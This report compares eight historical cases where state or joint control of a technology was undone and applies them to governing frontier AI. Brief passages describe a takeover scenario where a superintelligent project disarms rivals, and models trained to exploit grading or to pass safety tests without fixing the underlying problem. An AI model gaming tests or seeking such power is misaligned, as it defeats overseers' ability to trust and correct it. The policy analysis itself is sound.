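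Rubber gives the ratchet little support. The government sold its plants and its laboratory, and the only obligation it placed on the buyers was temporary. Radio supports it slightly better, since the Navy kept stations and a commercial role that it had not had before the war. But Daniels had wanted a larger role before 1917, and the war gave him the opportunity. The 1927 act that made the Navy's permission permanent also set up general regulation of radio, but that regulation had little to do with the war. It was mainly a response to broadcasters interfering with each other.

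Atomic energy seems to fit Higgs's ratchet best, because the government still has powers that nobody had imagined before the 1940s. But the ratchet is supposed to explain why powers outlast a crisis, and the danger from nuclear weapons has never ended, so the powers may have survived simply because the government still needs them. Congress also began to give up other parts of the monopoly in the middle of the arms race, whereas in Higgs's model retrenchment comes after the crisis has peaked.

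Coyne and Hall apply the ratchet to the American nuclear arsenal, treating the Second World War and the Cold War as two connected crises, and try to explain why the arsenal later shrank. The government dismantled many of its weapons but still let no one else in the country own one, which shows why Higgs's distinction between a government's size and its power matters.

### Which parts of emergency control last?

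| | State of the danger when control loosened | What the government gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | The war was over | Control of private stations | Its own coastal stations, some commercial traffic and a voice at RCA |
| Synthetic rubber | Supplies were still exposed, but substitutes existed | The plants and the laboratory | A weak claim on capacity for ten years |
| Atomic energy | Growing | The exclusive right to reactors and ownership of fuel | Weapons, secrecy, licensing and inspection |

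Governments gave up mostly the parts that had commercial value. Companies wanted to run radio stations, sell rubber and build reactors, and they lobbied or bid for the right. Atomic weapons had no legitimate private market, so no industry pressed Congress to end the government's monopoly on them. Polymer shows that a state can keep a profitable business if it wants to, but it was unusual in having its own staff and board. The US government relied on contractors to run its rubber plants, and those contractors were the obvious buyers.

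The government's powers over private companies outlasted its ownership when officials could use those powers routinely. The Atomic Energy Commission could refuse a license or inspect a reactor at any time, and it had permanent staff to do so. The government could use its claim on the rubber plants only in another emergency, so officials had no regular chance to test it. Bullard's role at RCA was weaker still, because he depended on the board's invitation.

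The level of danger does not predict when control loosened. The government opened reactors to private companies eight years after it created the atomic monopoly in 1946. It took longer than that after 1945 to sell the rubber plants, even though the nuclear danger was far greater and still rising. Danger seems to have mattered more in deciding which controls stayed. Congress kept the strictest controls on weapons and the information needed to make them, and replaced government ownership with licensing where it thought companies could operate safely.

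## Which causes recur when pooled or state control is undone?

No single cause explains all eight cases. In every one, some company, investor or customer stood to gain from the change, and in seven, officials at least somewhat preferred private business. But such parties also exist where governments keep control, so their presence alone is weak evidence of what caused the change. Studies of several hundred international organizations are a better guide to how often pooled arrangements end, although they track whether an organization survives rather than whether it still controls anything.

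### How often international organizations end

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, tracked 561 organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. About half of those had lasted less than twenty years, and the average lifespan was 23 years. That average excludes the organizations that were still operating, including 11 of the 24 founded before 1900.

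Many of the endings were not complete, because members replaced 61 organizations with a successor and merged 40 with another body. Only about 110, a fifth of all the organizations, disappeared because members dissolved them, let their treaties expire or left them inactive for more than ten years.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni estimated which organizations were most likely to end using a Cox proportional hazards model, which compares the rates at which organizations of the same age end while holding their other recorded features constant. Technical and scientific organizations ended at about 60% of the rate of economic ones, and European organizations at about seven times the rate of global ones. The risk of ending was highest in an organization's first thirty years and leveled off at around fifty years.

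Organizations with more members also lasted longer, and each extra member state was associated with an estimated rate of closure about 3% lower. But a large membership could be partly a result of survival, because the study counted members at the end of each organization's life, or in about 2015 if it was still running. Long-lived organizations had more time to attract members, and failing ones may have lost some before they closed.

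Wars and other political upheavals had a large effect. About 29% of existing organizations ended in the 1940s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War, compared with 5% in the 1980s. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) found that from 1939 to 1949 technical organizations ended at a rate of 16% per decade and other kinds at 38%. The rate for organizations less than ten years old was 55%.

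Technical organizations did slightly worse than the others during the Great Depression. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that they are less exposed to political conflict but more exposed to inventions that make their services obsolete. She did not test this directly, but Intelsat's loss of telephone traffic to undersea cables is a good example.

### Do staff, rules and withdrawals matter?

Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, studied 150 organizations, 36 of which had died by 2014 without being replaced or merged. Organizations with more than 50 staff died at a rate about 90% lower than smaller ones in one model, and 77% lower in a model covering the period since 1815. Only four large organizations died, including the League of Nations.

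This effect may be overstated, because some defunct organizations may have been wrongly classed as small. Their records are poor, and Debre and Dijkstra classed an organization as small if the literature gave no sign of a large staff.

Debre and Dijkstra think large staffs help organizations survive because officials have the means and motive to defend their employer. But Intelsat's managers campaigned to leave the treaty structure, and its director general became chief executive of the new privatized company. Staff who expect to keep their jobs after a privatization have much less reason to resist it, so a large staff may protect an organization from closure without keeping it under public control.

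Flexible rules mattered less than Debre and Dijkstra had expected. Withdrawal clauses, amendment procedures and loosely worded mandates made no clear difference to survival. Majority voting was a partial exception, with organizations that used it at higher risk in their first ten years and at lower risk later. The number of rival organizations in the same field also had no clear effect on deaths, but the study counted only other international organizations, not private rivals such as PanAmSat.

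*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) covers 532 organizations, of which 136 died between 1909 and 2014. Withdrawals in general had no clear effect on the risk of death in the following year, but the rate was about five times as high after a founding member withdrew. Withdrawals preceded only 7% of the deaths, or around ten organizations, so the estimate for founding members depends on very few cases.

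The model estimates that withdrawal by an economically powerful member almost eliminates an organization's risk of death. This is probably because no organization in the data died in the year after such a withdrawal, so the estimate isn't a realistic measure of the effect. The American record is consistent with organizations being able to survive a powerful member's departure. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, in an earlier draft by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, counted 11 organizations that the United States had left by 2014. None of them died, and the United States later rejoined five.

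The United States never left Intelsat, however. It stayed a member while licensing private competitors, which a count of withdrawals would miss.

### Would these studies count Intelsat as dead?

Under the studies' rules, Intelsat could be classified as having either survived or ended. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni treats an organization as the same one if it changes its name but its members and mandate change only slightly, and as having ended if its mandate changes more deeply. When Intelsat became ITSO, it kept its members and an amended version of its treaty, but it went from running satellites to supervising a company.

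The other two studies would probably count ITSO as alive, because it still has a secretariat, members and regular meetings, and because Intelsat's operations went to a company rather than to another international organization. The same reasoning applies to Inmarsat and IMSO. Euratom would count as alive under any of these rules, even though its Supply Agency stopped matching supply to demand for natural uranium in 1960.

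Death rates can therefore understate how often governments lose joint control of a technology. They can also overstate it, because Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts mergers as endings. When two European space organizations merged to form the European Space Agency in 1975, she counts both as having ended, although European governments still controlled the work. The studies also exclude control by a single state, so they leave out five of the eight cases here.

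### Six possible causes

The histories of the eight cases suggest six causes:

- *Loss of the founding rationale*: the threat, rivalry or shortage that justified control had ended or eased.
- *New competitors*: other suppliers or technologies could do the same job.
- *Budget pressure*: the owners wanted to raise money from the technology or stop paying for it.
- *Belief in markets*: officials favored private ownership or competition on principle.
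- *Gains to managers and investors*: people who ran the technology, or wanted to own it, expected to profit.
- *A dominant member changing its mind*: the most powerful state in a joint arrangement stopped supporting it.

In the table, "strong" means a cause was clearly present before control loosened and probably contributed. "Partial" means it was weak, came late or affected only some of the people involved. "Absent" means there is little sign of it. The last cause requires several members, so it is absent by definition where one state had control. The scores are judgments, and a reasonable person could move many of them by one step.

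| Case | Founding rationale lost | New competitors | Budget pressure | Belief in markets | Gains to managers and investors | Dominant member changed its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | Partial: the Cold War ended, but after the 1984 decision | Strong: cables and private satellites | Partial: managers wanted access to stock markets | Strong: US competition policy | Strong: managers and Lockheed Martin favored privatization | Strong: the US licensed rivals |
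| Inmarsat | Absent: ships still needed distress calls | Partial: rivals were planning networks | Strong: investors refused to fund new services | Partial: some members wanted open competition | Partial: investors wanted limited liability | Absent: no sign that one member forced it |
| Uranium enrichment | Strong: the military no longer needed the plants | Strong: Urenco, Eurodif and Russia | Partial: Congress wanted a high price | Strong: Nixon and Clinton both supported a sale | Strong: executives kept their jobs and earned more | Absent: one state |
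| Euratom fuel supply | Strong: the shortage never came | Partial: buyers could find their own suppliers | Absent: cost was not a main issue | Absent: governments mainly wanted cheap fuel | Partial: utilities gained, but not managers | Partial: France left the system but did not dominate it |
| Landsat (1985) | Absent: agencies still used the images | Absent: SPOT launched in 1986 | Strong: the White House wanted sales to cover costs | Strong: Reagan favored private operation | Partial: EOSAT expected sales and subsidies | Absent: one state |
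| Synthetic rubber | Partial: the war was over, but Asian supplies were exposed | Partial: natural rubber was available again | Absent: cost was not a main issue | Strong: the 1948 law favored private industry | Strong: contractors bought the plants they ran | Absent: one state |
| Radio | Strong: the war was over | Partial: Marconi could build new stations | Absent: cost was a minor complaint | Strong: the new Congress favored private industry | Strong: Marconi opposed Navy ownership | Absent: one state |
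| Atomic energy | Partial: the monopoly had failed, but the danger was growing | Partial: two other states had the bomb | Absent: little sign of it | Partial: for power plants but not weapons | Partial: companies wanted to build reactors | Absent: one state |

### Which cases break the patterns?

Belief in markets was a strong cause in five cases, more than any other cause, but it was not enough by itself. The Reagan administration had the same beliefs about the weather satellites as about Landsat, but failed to privatize the weather satellites. Canada also wanted to sell its wartime rubber plant, but kept it because no private buyer came forward. Belief in markets was not always necessary either. Euratom is the clearest example, since its members let the Supply Agency's powers weaken without any plan to privatize.

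Someone stood to gain privately in all eight cases. This doesn't help much in predicting when control will end, because someone would like to own almost any valuable technology. The people in charge don't always want to give up control. The Navy ran the radio stations in 1918 and asked Congress to let it keep them permanently.

Competition was a strong cause only for Intelsat and uranium enrichment. In both cases, rivals had taken much of the market years before privatization, so governments were giving up a business that no longer controlled its market. Landsat had no serious rival when EOSAT took it over in 1985. France's SPOT arrived the next year and later helped persuade Congress to take the program back. Foreign competition may therefore strengthen the case for state control, while domestic competitors usually want the state to stop restricting them.

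Governments also gave up control while the original need remained. Ships still needed distress calls when Inmarsat became a company, and federal agencies still needed Landsat's images. Governments can also keep control for years after the original need ends. The US government kept most of its rubber plants for almost ten years after Japan surrendered.

Budget pressure was important for Landsat and Inmarsat, but the enrichment corporation was paying dividends to the Treasury before its sale. Debre and Dijkstra also found no clear link between falling GDP in member countries and the death of international organizations. GDP is a crude measure of budget pressure, though, since a government can cut spending on a program while its economy grows.

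The evidence that a dominant member's change of mind undid control is strong only for Intelsat, so there is little basis for calling it a recurring cause. An organization can also survive opposition from a powerful state. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes how the United States pushed to close the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, at the end of the Second World War, partly because of the bank's wartime dealings with Germany. The United States was not one of the bank's founders, so this was outside pressure rather than a member's change of mind. European central bankers lobbied to save the bank, and it could pay for its work without contributions from governments. Intelsat also earned its own income, but it depended on the American market, so Congress could threaten it in a way that it could not have threatened the bank.

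None of the six causes scores as strong for atomic energy, yet Congress gave up much of the civilian monopoly within eight years of creating it in 1946. The six causes leave out an important change in those years, when companies began to have hopes of building useful power reactors. At first there had been no civilian nuclear industry for the monopoly to hold back. When a technology becomes commercially useful, it can attract competitors and investors and give officials a reason to think the market could run it. Several of the six causes may therefore result from this one change.

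### How long would control last at a constant risk?

A small yearly risk can add up to a large one over several decades. If governments have the same chance *h* of undoing a control every year, the control survives *T* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*T*.

| Yearly chance of ending | Survives 10 years | Survives 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |

If control had a 3% chance of ending each year, it would be fairly safe in any one year but would probably end within thirty years. In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data, an average of 0.7% of organizations died each year, a rate at which 81% would survive for thirty years. But the 0.7% excludes mergers and replacements, and probably also organizations that lost control of their technology but kept their name.

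A constant rate is unrealistic, because the risk depends heavily on world events. Including mergers and successions, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figures for each decade imply a yearly rate of about 0.5% in the 1980s, 2% in the 1990s and 3.4% in the 1940s.

The timing of the risk matters even if the average stays the same. A control that faces a 1% annual risk for twenty years and then a 7% annual risk for ten has a 40% chance of lasting all thirty, almost the same as at a constant 3%. But its chance of lasting the first twenty years is 82%, compared with 54% at the constant rate. This difference is very important if control is most needed early on.

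Controls also differ in how likely they are to end. Suppose half of a group have a 1% chance of ending each year and half have a 5% chance. After thirty years, 48% would survive, and more than three-quarters of the survivors would come from the safer half. The average yearly risk among survivors would have fallen from 3% to 1.9%, although none of them had become any safer. This could explain part of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's finding that older organizations are less likely to end. A new organization therefore can't count on becoming safer just by getting older.

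The eight cases cannot give a realistic value for *h*, because they leave out all the years when governments kept control of other technologies.

### What the eight cases cannot establish

Eight cases are too few to reliably separate the effects of six causes. Four causes score as strong for Intelsat, and any one of them might have been unnecessary. If the United States had kept private satellites out, for example, cables might still have ruined Intelsat's telephone business and led its members to privatize it.

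The table also has no comparison group, so controls that lasted might have similar scores. GPS, for example, has an enormous commercial market and foreign rivals, yet the US military still operates it. The weather satellites and Canada's rubber plant help a little, but they are only two examples, chosen for contrast.

Hindsight may also have influenced the scores. Historians and government auditors had good reason to investigate who profited from selling USEC or the rubber plants. They would have had less reason to look for people who hoped to profit from a sale that never happened.

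Finally, American politics could explain much of why belief in markets seems important. Belief in markets scores as a strong cause in five cases, and all five involved decisions by the US government or, for Intelsat, American pressure. It scores as partial for Inmarsat and absent for Euratom, the two cases where the United States had the least influence. A government more comfortable owning industry might keep control for much longer under the same conditions, and these cases give almost no evidence about how a country such as China would act.

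## How far do these cases apply to control of frontier AI?

The eight cases are a reasonable guide to AI control if AI advances over many years and no project gets far ahead. They are a poor guide if one project quickly becomes much more powerful than everyone else, because in every case somebody outside the controlling organization could end its control or get around it. AI also differs from the earlier technologies in ways that would make control harder to restore after a failure.

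### The plan for an "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's 2025 report on Intelsat, by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, makes the most explicit comparison between AI and one of these cases. Hadshar and MacAskill treat Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. Its satellites covered the globe by 1969, five years after the first agreements. They also take Intelsat as evidence that a leading country may choose to share control, because the United States had the money and technology to build a system alone.

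MacAskill's draft treaty, which Forethought published in January 2026, would give the United States 52% of the equity and eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that did not train frontier models without permission, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could decide most matters alone, but major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

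The two-thirds vote may restrain the United States less than it seems. Companies could buy equity but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. Only the requirement that five other founders agree would then stop it from making major decisions alone.

The treaty would be interim, like Intelsat's first agreements, and members would have to replace it within five years of AGI or by 2045. A committee of experts could decide when AGI had arrived. MacAskill only tentatively favors such a project and expects many of the details to be wrong.

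### What Intelsat's later history adds

The 2025 report concentrates on Intelsat's early years. Intelsat's later history is less encouraging for anyone who wants joint control to last.

The United States lost its majority in Intelsat through renegotiation, and eleven years after the new agreements took effect, it decided to allow private rivals. Its smaller role may have made it more willing to do so, but cheaper satellites and Reagan's preference for competition could explain the decision just as well.

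A similar renegotiation over AGI could go very differently. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms at first and wait for better ones. But if AGI increased the lead of whoever controlled it, the United States would be stronger in the second round of talks than in the first, and might refuse to give up anything.

Five years is also a short time for such talks. Intelsat's members took four years, from February 1969 to February 1973, to negotiate their permanent agreements and bring them into force. On that schedule, members of an AGI project would have to start within a year of AGI's arrival. They might also miss the deadline. Euratom's members missed theirs in 1964, and the old rules stayed in force. MacAskill's draft has no provision to prevent the same outcome for AGI, so a temporary American majority could last indefinitely.

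Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. Whether that is long enough for AI depends on the plan. It might be long enough for MacAskill, who wants at least a short-term monopoly so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments. He thinks pausing for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A monopoly as long as Intelsat's would be far too short for the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, which could last decades.

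### How AI differs from the earlier technologies

An AI monopoly would have much closer competitors than Intelsat did. PanAmSat launched its first satellite 24 years after Intelsat's founding agreements. Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months because of American export controls and a crackdown on training Chinese models with the outputs of American ones. With a lead of seven to nine months, an American project could pause for a few months once or twice before a Chinese competitor caught up.

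The size of the lead also depends on what one measures. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026. It was rated 1543 on a test of office work, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 1574 (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026). When British and American government institutes tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks that month (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), it scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). An official AI project could therefore lose its commercial monopoly well before competitors matched its most dangerous abilities.

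Control of AI is easier to lose because models can be copied. A company that wanted to compete with Intelsat had to build and launch its own satellites, whereas someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product. The thief would still need many chips to run the model at scale, so governments could limit the damage by controlling chips. The ease of copying also strengthens the case for state involvement. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND Corporation research which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from determined foreign governments without their own government's help.

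Developers can also catch up without stealing anything. By Epoch AI's measure, the best models with published weights were on average only about four months behind the best closed ones by May 2026. The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of public and private tests, found that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Falling costs also brought competitors into the satellite business, but they needed licenses, rockets and orbital positions, which governments could refuse. An AI developer mainly needs chips and electricity. As training becomes more efficient, developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability, so inspectors have less to look for.

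A single failure of control could also be much worse with AI. France bypassed Euratom's Supply Agency for years before the Commission found out, and no disaster followed. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of AIs more powerful than humans would be irreversible and probably catastrophic, so developers may not be able to learn from their mistakes. Most people would call a satellite organization a success if it did its job in 29 years out of 30, but an AI control with the same record might allow a catastrophe in the remaining year. Survival rates for international organizations therefore overstate how much protection similar organizations would provide against AI. But the severity of the danger might persuade governments to keep control longer, as they have with nuclear weapons.

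A fast transition to advanced AI could make the unwinding of control less of a problem. If the acute risk period lasted two years, even the Navy's control of private radio stations, which lasted less than three, would have been long enough. But governments would also have very little time to establish control. Intelsat achieved global coverage eight years after President Kennedy's public commitment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, expects ordinary regulation to fall behind in a fast transition. He compares the problem to a military campaign, in which commanders have to use their judgment because nobody can write regulations quickly enough.

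State control of AI would probably be easier to undo than control of satellites or uranium enrichment, because private companies already lead AI development and own almost all the advanced chips. The US government, by contrast, developed much of the early satellite technology and paid for the first enrichment plants. Radio is the closest match, because the Navy took over a working private business and Congress refused to let the Navy keep a monopoly. The rubber program is also relevant to MacAskill's plan, in which companies would develop AGI under contract. The companies that had run the government's rubber plants bought most of them, and AI contractors would be the obvious buyers if the project's members ever decided to sell.

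Governments in late 2026 mostly test AI models and restrict some releases. Their powers have changed quickly. In 2023, President Biden required companies to share safety test results with the US government, but the requirement lasted only until January 2025. Some people now want the state to do far more. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control, while *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes nationalization. *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers joint governance to government control alone, despite his unease about private companies building AI.

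The commercial uses of AI would also be harder to separate from the military ones. Congress could let companies own reactors and still forbid them to make bombs, partly because reactor fuel and weapons material are physically different. But the same AI model can prepare a spreadsheet and help plan an attack. A government could sell restricted access to a model it controlled, but if it handed over the whole model for commercial use, it would hand over the dangerous abilities too.

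The supply of advanced chips gives American allies more influence over AI than they had over satellites. The United States did not need their technology in 1985, when it began licensing Intelsat's rivals over their objections. For AI, it depends on the Dutch company ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines, and on TSMC, a chip manufacturer in Taiwan. Allies could threaten to withhold these machines and chips if the United States undermined a joint project. But MacAskill's draft leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, so TSMC's home government would not have a founder's vote. The threat would also weaken once the United States had enough chips to develop AGI.

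### Could control of AI become permanent?

Some researchers worry more about control that nobody could undo. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes one such scenario, in which the board of the first AGI project decides what its AI systems will value and whom they will obey. The systems then improve so quickly that the project reaches superintelligence long before anyone else. The project could use these systems to automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from building a rival. From then on, other people would have only as much power as the project chose to give them.

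The causes that undid control in the eight cases would have little effect on such a project, because it could block competitors, would not need investors, and might be able to ignore the governments that founded it. An interim clause would be useless unless members could still enforce it, which is one reason MacAskill's draft would let other founders shut down the project's data centers.

MacAskill and Hadshar think this danger strengthens the case for a temporary, government-led project run by several democracies. In their simple model of the benefit, each country's leader has a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and several leaders would have to agree. If the leaders' intentions are independent, the chance that all *n* of them would want it is 0.2^*n*, or 0.16% for four countries.

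That figure is probably much too low, because democracies can become more authoritarian at the same time and for the same reasons. A 5% chance of a political shift that affected all four countries would make the risk at least 5%, about thirty times the model's estimate. The model also assumes that four governments have to agree, but in MacAskill's draft the United States could make most decisions alone. The protection therefore depends heavily on which decisions count as major and whether the other founders can enforce their veto.

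An expiry date protects against permanent control, but it may end useful control too soon. If AGI arrived in 2028, for example, members would have to replace the treaty by 2033 even if AI was still dangerous. They could agree to keep strong controls, but any government that wanted weaker ones could demand them then.

Which danger is greater depends mainly on how fast AI improves and whether one project gets most of the benefit. A seven-month lead is short if competitors keep improving at a similar rate, but it could be decisive if the leading project's AI did many years' worth of research in that time. The historical cases are most useful if competitors keep improving at a similar rate, because they can then still weaken a monopoly.

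### Would keeping AI in companies avoid the problem?

Bostrom proposes *open global investment*, which would leave AGI development to one or more companies and let people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Each company's host government would set safety rules and could block the release of dangerous products, but would promise not to nationalize the company. Since the state would never own the technology, it would have nothing to privatize later. Bostrom points out that Intelsat itself became a company, and that its shares were publicly traded from 2013 to 2020. He presents his model as a practical option for the period before full superintelligence, and says the current situation already resembles it.

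He thinks property rights may be a safer foundation than treaties. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full cooperation between their countries on atomic energy after the war, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946. Congress can also override a ratified treaty by passing a later law, and foreign governments then have no remedy in American courts. The Constitution, however, requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

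This protects shareholders' money better than their control. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) describes how the government might take over Anthropic by seizing two shares. One lets a trust appoint most of the board, and the other gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on other matters. Neither has any claim to the company's profits. A court would probably still put some value on controlling Anthropic, but Porcaro thinks that value could be far below the company's target valuation of $1.4 trillion. He considers such a seizure legally novel and unlikely soon, and the President might need approval from Congress.

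Bostrom's own example has a similar weakness. He imagines ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If 1% of the shares were special, a government could get 91% of the votes by seizing 1% of the equity. Bostrom would prefer to distribute votes widely, which would make a seizure more expensive. But founders often want to keep control, and Anthropic's structure suggests that investors will accept this.

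Wide ownership is also meant to protect companies from government seizure, because rich and powerful shareholders would lose money. Those shareholders might also oppose a safety rule that stopped a company from training its next model. Foreign governments that owned shares would have a similar conflict of interest, like the Intelsat signatories that also issued satellite licenses. Under open global investment, there would be no state-owned AI project to sell, but governments could still weaken or abandon their oversight of the companies.

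MacAskill and Hadshar doubt that AGI would stay private. They expect that if a company were about to build it, its government would step in, probably in a hurry and without involving other countries. Bostrom thinks that a fast transition might require very close cooperation between company and government, perhaps even a public-private partnership. If an emergency turned that partnership into a takeover, officials would have to decide when to give the company back, probably without terms agreed in advance.

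## Why might AI controls be dismantled before the danger has passed?

Governments could easily dismantle AI controls too early, because years without a disaster look much the same whether AI has become safe or the controls are still preventing harm. Controls would also become more expensive to keep as AI improved, and companies, new leaders and foreign competitors would add to the pressure to lift them. In June 2026 the United States restricted two of Anthropic's models and lifted the restrictions within three weeks, although it had a better reason than the lack of a disaster. Controls that outlast the danger also have serious drawbacks, and officials could use the same uncertainty to justify keeping them forever.

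### How much does a quiet period prove?

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that the acute risk period is over. If it is over, every year will certainly pass without a catastrophe. If it isn't over but the controls hold, each year has a 95% chance of passing quietly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance that the danger is over after five quiet years:

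0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95^5) ≈ 0.56

Five quiet years raise the probability that the danger has passed only from 50% to 56%, because there was a 77% chance of seeing five quiet years even if AI was still dangerous.

Quiet years are better evidence when controls are weaker, because a remaining danger would then probably have caused a catastrophe by now:

| Chance of a quiet year if the danger remains | Probability it is over after 5 quiet years | After 10 quiet years | Quiet years needed to reach 90% |
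|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 51% | 53% | 219 |
| 95% | 56% | 63% | 43 |
| 80% | 75% | 90% | 10 |
| 50% | 97% | Over 99% | 4 |

This would be a very bad reason to weaken controls. In the 80% row, the government starts with a one-in-three chance of a catastrophe within five years.

The government also needs to know what would happen if it lifted the controls, and it can't learn that from years without a catastrophe while they are in place. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the danger remains, and that while it does, lifting the controls would raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 20%. After five years under control without a catastrophe, there is still a 44% chance that the danger remains. Lifting the controls would therefore raise the risk of a catastrophe in the next year from about 2% to about 9%.

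Officials probably wouldn't know how well their controls worked either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the danger is over, in which case every year will be quiet. If the danger remains, the controls are equally likely to be strong, with a 99% chance of a quiet year, or weak, with an 80% chance. Five quiet years would raise the probability that the danger is over from 50% to 61%. But if the danger remains, they would also raise the probability that the controls are strong from 50% to 74%. Quiet years would therefore be evidence both that AI is safer and that the controls are more worth keeping.

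These examples assume that the danger stays constant, which favors relaxing controls. AI keeps improving, so five years without a catastrophe from today's models would be weaker evidence about later models. Officials could learn more from near misses. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cites recent cybersecurity incidents at AI companies as evidence that developers already have trouble monitoring and controlling new models. Such incidents suggest that a danger remains even if no catastrophe has happened.

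Malaria shows what can happen when governments cut protection that has worked. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 75 occasions since the 1930s when the disease came back after control programs had reduced it, and attributed 68 of them at least partly to the programs being weakened, most often by a lack of money. Sri Lanka stopped routine spraying after recording only 17 cases in 1963, and by 1969 it had more than half a million.

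The review counted only places where malaria returned, so it can't show how often governments cut a program without harm. Mistakes in malaria control may also be easier to correct than mistakes in AI control, since a country can start spraying again after an outbreak.

### Would experts agree that the danger was over?

Experts might settle whether the danger has passed if they agreed on what to look for, but in November 2026 they disagreed widely. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The concern is that training rewards models for high scores, whether or not they help people, and that the models are learning to exploit the grading.

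Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to improve quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They expect the speed of AI's effects on the world to depend on how fast people and organizations change, and they consider societal resilience the most neglected defense.

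These views suggest different tests for when to relax controls. Someone with Christiano's concerns would probably want evidence that training no longer teaches models to cheat. Someone who agrees with Kapoor and his coauthors might care more about whether institutions could withstand AI failures and misuse. Training could improve greatly while institutions remained almost as vulnerable as before, or the reverse.

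Quiet years would do little to reduce the disagreement between the two sides. Under the 95% assumption, five quiet years would raise one person's confidence that the danger was over from 10% to 13%, and another's from 90% to 92%.

Experts also disagree about trends that should be easier to measure. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that AI capabilities began improving faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August 2026.

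Even if experts agreed, governments might not accept their answer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a government could weigh mass unemployment against rogue AI differently from an expert council, or tolerate more risk.

### What pressures would build up?

Limits on AI would delay its benefits, which the Institute for Progress says include faster economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases. The lost growth would add up over time. If a limit reduced yearly growth from 3% to 2%, the economy would be 1% smaller after one year, and 9% smaller after ten, than it would have been without the limit. Under the 95% assumption, ten quiet years would have raised the chance that the danger was over only to 63%. Voters would feel the lost growth, but they wouldn't see any catastrophes the controls had prevented.

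AI companies would have a more direct interest in looser limits. Finke expects them to work hard to meet any official condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not AI had become safer. They might, for instance, train models to pass a required test without fixing the problem the test was meant to detect.

But not everyone in the industry wants weaker controls. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have also suggested they would support managing the pace. Still, a company that sincerely supports limits on everyone could fight a limit that applied only to its own products.

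New leaders can remove a control before anyone knows whether it works. President Biden's requirement that companies share safety test results lasted less than two years. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift in focus since then from AI safety (such as making AI follow human values) toward security threats (such as cyberattacks). A government that cares about different risks may see no reason to keep its predecessor's controls.

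In May 2025 the Trump administration also rescinded a Biden rule that would have put model weights on the export control list, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. When the administration wanted to use export controls against Anthropic thirteen months later, it had to do so without that rule. The rule might not have been enough anyway, since customers can use a model remotely without receiving its weights.

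Governments would also find it harder to restrict their own companies while foreign ones were catching up. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that American chip controls failed to stop China from narrowing the gap. It reports that in late 2024 Chinese models with published weights had less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives users access to many models, and that by 2026 they had about 61% of usage among the top models. These figures measure popularity more than ability, and the models' low prices could explain much of the increase. But a government could find controls hard to defend on commercial grounds before foreign models became as dangerous as domestic ones.

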